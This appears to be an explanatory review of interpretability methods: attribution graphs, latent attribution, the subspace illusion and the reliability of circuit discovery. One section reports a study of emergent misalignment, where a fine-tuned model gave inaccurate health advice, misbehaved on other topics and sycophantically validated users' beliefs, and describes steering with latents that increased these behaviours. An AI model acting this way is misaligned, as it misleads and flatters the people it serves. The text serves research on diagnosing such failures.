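A feature's effect on the output passes through many later nonlinear steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid approximating those steps by building a second model in which features affect each other linearly. They replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a large dictionary of features that imitates the blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the procedure is:

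1. Run the original model and store its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP block with the transcoder's features.
3. Add back the difference between the real and the imitated MLP output as a constant, called an error node, at every layer and token.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their stored values.

The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. In it, the effect of an active feature s on the input of a later feature t is

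effect of s on t = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is gradient times activation, and it is exact because everything between the two features is linear. The effects of earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes add up to the input of t. Researchers draw them as connections in an attribution graph.

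Learned features still have thresholds. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 1.2 from one feature, 0.6 from another and −0.3 from an error node. Its input and activation are both 1.5. Removing the second feature lowers the input by 0.6 to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. Linear attribution is exact for a single connection but can fail for any path with two or more steps.

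To rank features over longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection, rescale the connections into each unit so that they sum to 1, multiply the fractions along each path, and add up the paths. This measure of influence can't show cancellation. Suppose a feature is the only input to two others, which are the only inputs to the logit and contribute +3 and −3. Its influence is 1, the maximum, but removing it leaves the logit unchanged. They use influence to choose which units to keep in the graph. This pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the units and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

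For the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its rough size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The rough size stayed the same, but the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, which ends in the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

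### How well does the replacement fit?

The arithmetic on each connection is exact, but it's uncertain whether the original model works like its replacement. Their outputs match on the prompt itself because the error nodes force them to, so that match isn't evidence that the models work alike. Without the error nodes and the freezing, the replacement built from the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

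A stronger test is to change activations and check whether the effects match the predictions. On 20 prompts, researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The rank correlation with the graph's influence scores was 0.72. They also made matching changes in the two models and compared the responses. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Both measures got much worse over further layers, and the size of the response became less reliable than its direction. The frozen normalisation may explain the errors in size.

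These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers held the original model's attention weights fixed too, so effects that pass through attention couldn't count against the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that an experiment is nearly certain to confirm a direct connection, since it adds one feature's vector to the stream and reads the result through the same fixed weights. The informative tests are those of indirect effects, where changing A changes B, which then changes C. In their case studies they usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features well past zero to change the answer.

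Error nodes also limit the graphs because they send effects to later features but receive none, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. When each layer had its own transcoder, only 37% traced back to the tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal.

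Inactive features are missing from the graph because an activation of zero gives a score of zero, but their inactivity can help explain the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher has to find out why the features for being unable to answer stayed off, either by choosing inactive features by hand or by comparing two prompts.

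A replacement model can also oversimplify the original model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", features for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other over several layers when each layer has its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder merges these steps into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but less faithful if the original model does use that loop.

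### The missing attention patterns

Freezing attention is the biggest drawback. As with relevance patching's rule for attention, an attribution graph can show what a head copied from one token to another, but not why it attended there. For example, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the head attended to it because it also followed "Aunt".

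Attribution graphs explain answers to multiple-choice questions especially poorly. For a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens after "(B)" but omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

One proposed remedy is to attribute attention scores to pairs of features. With normalisation fixed, a query and a key are each linear in their token's residual stream, so if both streams are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In July 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and added the results to attribution graphs. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, and several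 heads may perform one function together, in which case the pairs for any single head don't fully explain it.

The division into pairs is exact for the attention score, but the score then passes through a softmax. If a pair supplies 4 units of a score that is 6 units above the competing score, removing the pair lowers the attention weight only from 0.998 to 0.88. Estimating how much the pair changed the head's output therefore runs into the same saturation that causes trouble for attribution patching.

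Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended attribution graphs.

### Latent attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used feature scores to look for the causes of bad behaviour. Their model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other topics too, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to bad answers. Each pair had one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

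They score each latent, their word for an autoencoder's feature, at each token t of the prompt:

δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at a middle layer, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss. The loss is lower when the completion is more probable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along dᵢ returned to its average. If the gradient along dᵢ is −0.2 and the component is 3 above average, the score is 0.6. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's. They then averaged these differences over the pairs and kept the top 100 of about 2 million latents.

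They then steered with each of the 100 latents, adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote. GPT-5 graded the new completions. Many of the latents made the misaligned model behave better, or made a separate, aligned model behave worse. The researchers repeated the study, using 148 pairs, on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent came first in both studies. Its direction is close to those of tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. It was also the strongest latent for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

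In both studies, more of the top 100 latents by attribution could steer the models than of the top 100 by difference in activation, and their average effect was larger. This supports using attribution to shortlist latents, but the lists differ in more than the gradient. The attribution list was made by comparing good and bad completions from one model, and the activation list by comparing two models.

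Steering also shows only that a latent could cause a completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that a gradient finds such latents, whereas attribution finds those that did cause it, so steering doesn't test what the score estimates. They don't report the direct test, which is to set each latent's component to its average on the original prompts and measure the loss. This takes 7,000 forward passes for 100 latents and 70 completions.

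They state two limits of the formula. It works poorly under saturation, where they suggest integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation instead. It also ignores the autoencoder's encoder, which determines which latents are on. Because the directions in a dictionary overlap, the formula can credit a latent that is off. For example, if another latent is active at 5 and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, the activation has a component of 3 along the inactive latent's direction.

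### The subspace illusion

Intervening on a direction can mislead even when no approximation is involved. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) studies patches that copy only the part of an activation along one direction v from one prompt to another. For such a patch to work, the two prompts' activations must differ along v, and changing the activation along v must change the output. The result is misleading when v gets these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that activations differ along it between the prompts but later layers don't use it. The other is dormant, meaning that activations hardly vary along it on real inputs but later layers would respond if they did.

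A small linear network shows how. Its input x is 1 or −1, its hidden units are h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore equals x, and the input affects it only through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for both inputs. The table shows the results of patching activations from x = 1 into the run on x = −1.

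| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The mixed direction flips the output as completely as the third unit does, because the difference in the first unit activates the second. The third unit, which normally determines the output, stays unchanged. A gradient estimate along the mixed direction is exact because the network is linear, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses that direction.

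Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second and the later heads that copy the right name, and it plays little part in the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction in that block's neuron activations so that patching it would change the output in the desired way. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching all the block's neurons at once raised it by 8%.

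The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. When the researchers removed the trained direction's component in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the block random weights. In GPT-2 XL, similar directions changed which fact the model recalled, although patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

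Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream instead, where information can't bypass the patch through a skip connection. They also recommend checking these directions in ways other than measuring their effect on the output. A direction they found in the stream after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 140.7%. When they removed the component that the name-copying heads don't read, the direction lowered it by 127.5%.

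### When a part does more than the whole

In the MLP example, one direction has a larger effect than all the neurons together. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains when this can happen. Let δ be the difference between two activation vectors and w the gradient of the metric. To first order, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the metric by (w · d)(d · δ), and the effects of directions at right angles to each other add up to w · δ, the effect of patching everything. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. The largest effect of any one direction is

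½(w · δ + ‖w‖‖δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and δ. With δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching everything gives 1, the halfway direction gives 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it gives −0.21. With w = (0, 1), patching everything gives 0, but the halfway direction still gives 0.5. The second case has the form of the illusion.

DAS training often favours directions with larger effects than the whole state, because the usual objective is to make the other prompt's answer as probable as possible. In six models with up to a billion parameters, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess. Training DAS to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of it. Attribution patching of the whole state isn't prone to this excess, because it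 estimates the whole state's effect without choosing a direction.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't settle whether the direction is illusory. In a linear network like the one in the table, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. Researchers also disagree about the word "illusion". *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who would treat well-supported cases as evidence of causal structure that the model has but doesn't normally use.

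Sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem than DAS because they learn directions that reconstruct activations rather than directions that maximise an effect. But choosing among their features by score can bring some of the problem back. Latent attribution also multiplies a gradient by a change along one direction, so it favours latents whose directions lie between the gradient and the change, and a search through 2 million latents may find some that do so by accident. The rule that the parts add up to the whole doesn't hold for a dictionary of overlapping directions, but the effect of replacing the entire activation is still a useful comparison. If the top latents score far above it, their scores may reflect the search more than what the model did.

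## How do attribution errors become wrong claims about mechanisms?

Suppose a paper states that GPT-2 small solves the indirect-object task with a circuit of 20 attention heads, one of which detects the repeated name. To reach this conclusion, the researchers scored and ranked the heads, kept the top 20, tested them together and described what each one does. Others may then edit the model based on that description. An error at one step carries over to the next, and different errors need different tests.

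| Step | What can go wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The estimate misses the real effect, or the contrasting prompt hides it | Exact patching; a second contrast |
| Ranking | Components change places when the prompts change | Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts |
| Cut-off | An important component falls just below the line | Patching beyond the line; patching random subsets of the rest |
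| Circuit | Parts that only matter together are missing, or the parts serve every task | Joint interventions, on held-out prompts and on other tasks |
| Description | The label doesn't fit what the component does | Predictions about new inputs |
| Intervention | The edit damages other behaviours | Measuring those behaviours after the edit |

### One head below the cut-off

Zhang and Wang trace such an error in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads, so they could patch each one exactly. On 50 indirect-object prompts, patching head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) changed the log-probability of the right name by 0.765, a factor of about 2.1 in probability, making it the seventh most important head. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4, and ranked the head 27th.

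A researcher who keeps the top 10, 15, 20 or 26 heads by attribution patching therefore loses L4H11 every time. The estimated top 20 contains 95% of the true top 20, so L4H11 is the only head missing, yet it matters more than 13 of the 19 heads correctly included.

Measures of the whole ranking barely register the loss. Zhang and Wang use Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

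The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. If the ranking were perfect except that L4H11 had dropped from 7th to 27th, only 20 pairs would be in the wrong order and τ would be 0.996. This also explains why the second-order correction raised L4H11 from 27th to 12th without improving the overall ranking, since a move of 15 places can't change τ by more than 0.003. A top ten based on the corrected scores would still leave out the head.

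Exact patching of the estimated top 20 would not have found L4H11 either, because the head was not among the 20. It would only have shown which of those heads have smaller effects than estimated. Patching the top 30 and keeping the best 20 would have found it. The curvature warning described earlier would also have caught it, since the head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

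Better attribution scores usually lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang applied their multi-step correction to single connections in six model-task combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In five, it produced better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where plain EAP produced the circuits closest to the model's behaviour.

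### Overlap and faithfulness

Researchers then test the selected components and connections together by measuring the circuit's faithfulness. A score of 1 matches the full model's performance, and 0 matches its performance on the contrasting prompts. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1% to 2% of the connections and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

Many earlier studies evaluated a new circuit by how much it overlapped with a known one. This can be badly misleading, since one EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the known indirect-object components but had a faithfulness of zero. If information has to pass through ten connections in a row, a circuit with only nine of them overlaps 90% with the correct one but transmits none of the information.

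Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that common faithfulness measures are not robust to choices in the evaluation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a measure gives the worse of two circuits the higher score. They took four circuits that earlier researchers had identified in language models and swapped some components for others to make variants of the same size. They scored each variant's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, then checked the variant's answers on 100 new prompts.

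When the parts outside the circuit took their activations from other prompts, the variant with worse answers had the higher faithfulness score in 4% to 8% of pairs. In those pairs, it was only 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate on average. With zero ablation on the later-year task, the worse variant scored higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and in those pairs it gave valid years 26 percentage points less often on average. Among circuits found by automated methods, the worse variant scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with activations from other prompts.

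Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the replaced activations, which give the circuit's own components inputs they wouldn't normally receive, so a circuit can score well because it handles those unusual inputs. When they restored some of the normal activations in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. Their standard for the better circuit isn't neutral, though, because it also runs each circuit with replaced activations and counts answers rather than comparing probabilities. The experiment shows that two reasonable measures can rank circuits differently, but neither measure shows whether a circuit is the mechanism.

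### Two methods, two circuits

If attribution scores reliably identified a task's circuit, two good methods should find similar circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching on six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks by score. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples.

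The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example averaged 0.36. To compare circuits, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, which means that circuits of equal size would share 37% of their components. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, equivalent to sharing 72%. Two random selections of a tenth of the model's components would have an index of about 0.05, so the two methods agree more than they would by chance, but less than EAP-IG agrees with itself across unrelated tasks.

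One reason is that both methods, especially EAP-IG, tend to select MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 94% and 99% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, only 26 of which are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is about 23 components. If two circuits of that size each contain 22 MLP blocks, they must share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks are.

Li and Subramani then tested two properties that a task's circuit should have. It should be consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons as the units.

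| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. An early test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

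A standard ablation test would have missed that the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. For five of the six tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Another task's circuit would often have passed the same test, but a researcher could take the result as proof that the circuit performs the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, so deleting them is a poor way to remove a single behaviour. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mainly attended to the beginning-of-text marker.

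Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that weren't also in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A coarse circuit can therefore contain components specific to one task, but researchers have to separate them from the components the model needs for every task.

### Scores that change with the prompts

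Circuits also vary when the method stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a circuit for a task is an estimate from a sample. Researchers want to know a component's average effect over all prompts of that kind, but they only see the average over the prompts they chose.

Suppose the true average effects of two heads are 0.10 and 0.09, and each head's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they vary independently, the standard error of the difference between the two averages over 100 prompts is 0.028, almost three times the real difference. Reducing the standard error to half the real difference would take about 3,200 prompts. If the cut-off for including a head in the circuit lies between the two, the choice between them is close to random, and a tiny change in the measured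 averages changes the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object, later-year and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then reran the whole search on each. In other tests they used new prompts, paraphrased the original ones, varied the size of the noise that produced the contrast, or changed the method's settings.

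The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each connection's effect exactly, and even the exact effects varied widely between prompts. The gradient estimates added more variation, which exact patching would remove. The rest would remain because the model uses its connections to different degrees on different prompts.

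### Can different circuits express one mechanism?

However, two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In the earlier redundancy example, m = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), a circuit with only h₁ and a circuit with only h₂ both reproduce the full output. They share no units, but it would be odd to say the model has two ways of performing the task just because a search happened to keep one unit or the other.

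In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, so that A B C D … A B C should continue with D. There were five conditions, four using words from different frequency bands in the training data and one using a mixture of all four bands. They ran the search method ACDC on each model with three datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

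Circuits for rare and common words differed only slightly more than circuits from two datasets of equally common words. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.366 between circuits from different conditions and 0.385 between circuits from the same condition.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the added connections' own condition. Adding random connections gave only 1% to 3%. If the extra connections for rare words carried out a computation for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words.

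In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The connections shared by all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. Keeping only the connections common to every circuit is therefore a bad way to find the mechanism, because it discards connections that can substitute for each other, even if the model needs some of them.

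Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected the difference, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. For the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points, or mechanisms that differ only in the token positions or features they use.

The reply is convincing for this task but doesn't hold everywhere. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with three people instead of two. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on another variant of the same task. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither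 did in 7.

All nine pairs for sequence copying worked in both directions, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues. For the indirect-object task, only 3 of 21 pairs did. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a named box, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

Some of the smaller failures may be noise. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance differences between test prompts, but not for the possibility that a second search on the same variant would find a different circuit. Noise can't easily explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, which suggests that the model needs at least some different connections for the eighth object.

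Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. They then searched on an equal mixture of both tasks and found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, about as good as the separate circuits or better. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

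The number of circuits that a search finds therefore doesn't establish the number of mechanisms. A circuit that works on two kinds of input doesn't prove anything either, since the mixed circuit did too. It is more informative to ask what the differing parts contribute, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. For EAP-IG and relevance patching, one could start with the components that both methods selected, add those that only one selected, and measure the gain on each task. The Jaccard index of 0.23 between their selections isn't enough to show whether the methods found different mechanisms. But EAP-IG also took more of its components from early layers than relevance patching did, which is harder to explain as a random choice between interchangeable parts.

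### Describing a component

A head can have an accurate score and belong to a faithful circuit but still be described incorrectly. L4H11 seems to be an example. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, which attends from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues, who worked out the indirect-object circuit by hand, listed it as a previous-token head, which attends from each word to the one before.

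The two descriptions predict different attention patterns. A duplicate-token head should show isolated points where words repeat, while a previous-token head should show a line along the diagonal regardless of the words. Zhang and Wang report a diagonal pattern, which better fits the older description, a previous-token head. A researcher could confirm this on random text without repeated words, where a previous-token head would still attend to the previous token and a duplicate-token head would have no duplicates to attend to. Neither patching nor faithfulness would reveal the mistake, because both measure how much a head matters rather than what it detects.

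### Three causes of disagreement

When two analyses disagree about a component or a circuit, the first step is to rule out estimation error by patching the component exactly, on the same prompts and with the same metric. L4H11 is a clear case of estimation error. More accurate estimates or more runs of exact patching fix this kind of error.

A badly chosen contrast can mislead even if every measurement is exact, because the comparison leaves out whatever is the same on both prompts. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a head whose query doesn't differ between the prompts. The query then shows almost no effect, although the head may need it to find the right word. They therefore score each head's output as well as its queries, keys and values. The general remedy is to try a contrast that changes something else, and to state the claim relative to the contrast used.

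Neither remedy helps when more than one explanation fits. In the redundancy example, the measurements are exact and the contrast is reasonable, but there is no fact about which of the two one-unit circuits is right. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and coauthors enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions and found many circuits that made no errors, each open to several interpretations. In such cases, a researcher can report all the circuits that pass the tests, or claim only what their functions have in common.

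### What each check can establish

Exact patching of the top candidates measures the real effect of each tested component for the chosen prompts, contrast and metric. It misses components that scored too low to be tested, so the shortlist should include more components than the researcher intends to keep.

Patching random subsets of the components outside the shortlist helps bound the size of any missed effect. Kramár and colleagues compare the runs that patched a given component with the runs that didn't, then look for the smallest effect size that a statistical test can rule out for all of these components.

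Suppose a component was in half of 1,000 runs, and the metric fell by an average of 0.52 with it and 0.50 without it. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is 0.025, so one can rule out an effect above about 0.08 with 99% confidence. A missed head with an effect of 0.765 would be easy to detect.

The bound is less reliable when components interact, but the comparison may then reveal something that single patches can't. If two components back each other up and each is in half the runs, a run that includes one has a 50% chance of including the other, so each appears to have half of their joint effect.

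**Joint interventions** test the circuit as a whole. Zhang and colleagues caution that components whose separate effects are estimated accurately may not form a faithful circuit together. Researchers can ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether it is sufficient, or ablate the circuit to test whether the model needs it. The second test needs a comparison with ablating a random set of the same size and ablating other tasks' circuits, as Li and Subramani did. Even a clear result doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since removing any one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent.

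The test also has to use the circuit that the researcher reports. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component instead of only the selected connections, which makes the tested circuit much larger than the reported one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Held-out prompts test whether a circuit works beyond the examples used to find it. Geng and colleagues used separate prompts to find, score and test circuits. A circuit that works on new prompts of the same kind may still fail on other variants of the task, as Rai and colleagues found circuits often do, and it may contain more than one mechanism.

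**Stability certificates** guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't change which components are in the circuit. Anani and colleagues obtain them with any search method as follows:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples, and repeat both steps many times.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ of them, and otherwise make no decision.

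The decisions are then certified for up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where r is the largest whole number not above

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

A random deletion removes all r changed examples with probability pʳ, and what remains is then the same as if nobody had changed the dataset. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. The component keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 1/2, which gives the formula.

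With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers five changes, but each search uses only about a tenth of the examples. Raising τ increases the number of changes to six at most, so the guarantee covers a few odd prompts but not paraphrasing the whole dataset. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues state. They promise the same decision on the changed dataset, but the formula guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. If a component had 96% of the votes and someone added a prompt that excluded it from every search using that prompt, its share would fall to 86%, which is below τ, and the procedure would no longer make a decision.

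In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than the ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with equal or better accuracy. But leaving out unstable parts can be harmful, as it was for the copying circuits when only the connections common to every condition remained.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the scores are right. If attribution patching underestimates L4H11 on almost every prompt, the head will be missing from almost every circuit, and the procedure will certify that it doesn't belong.
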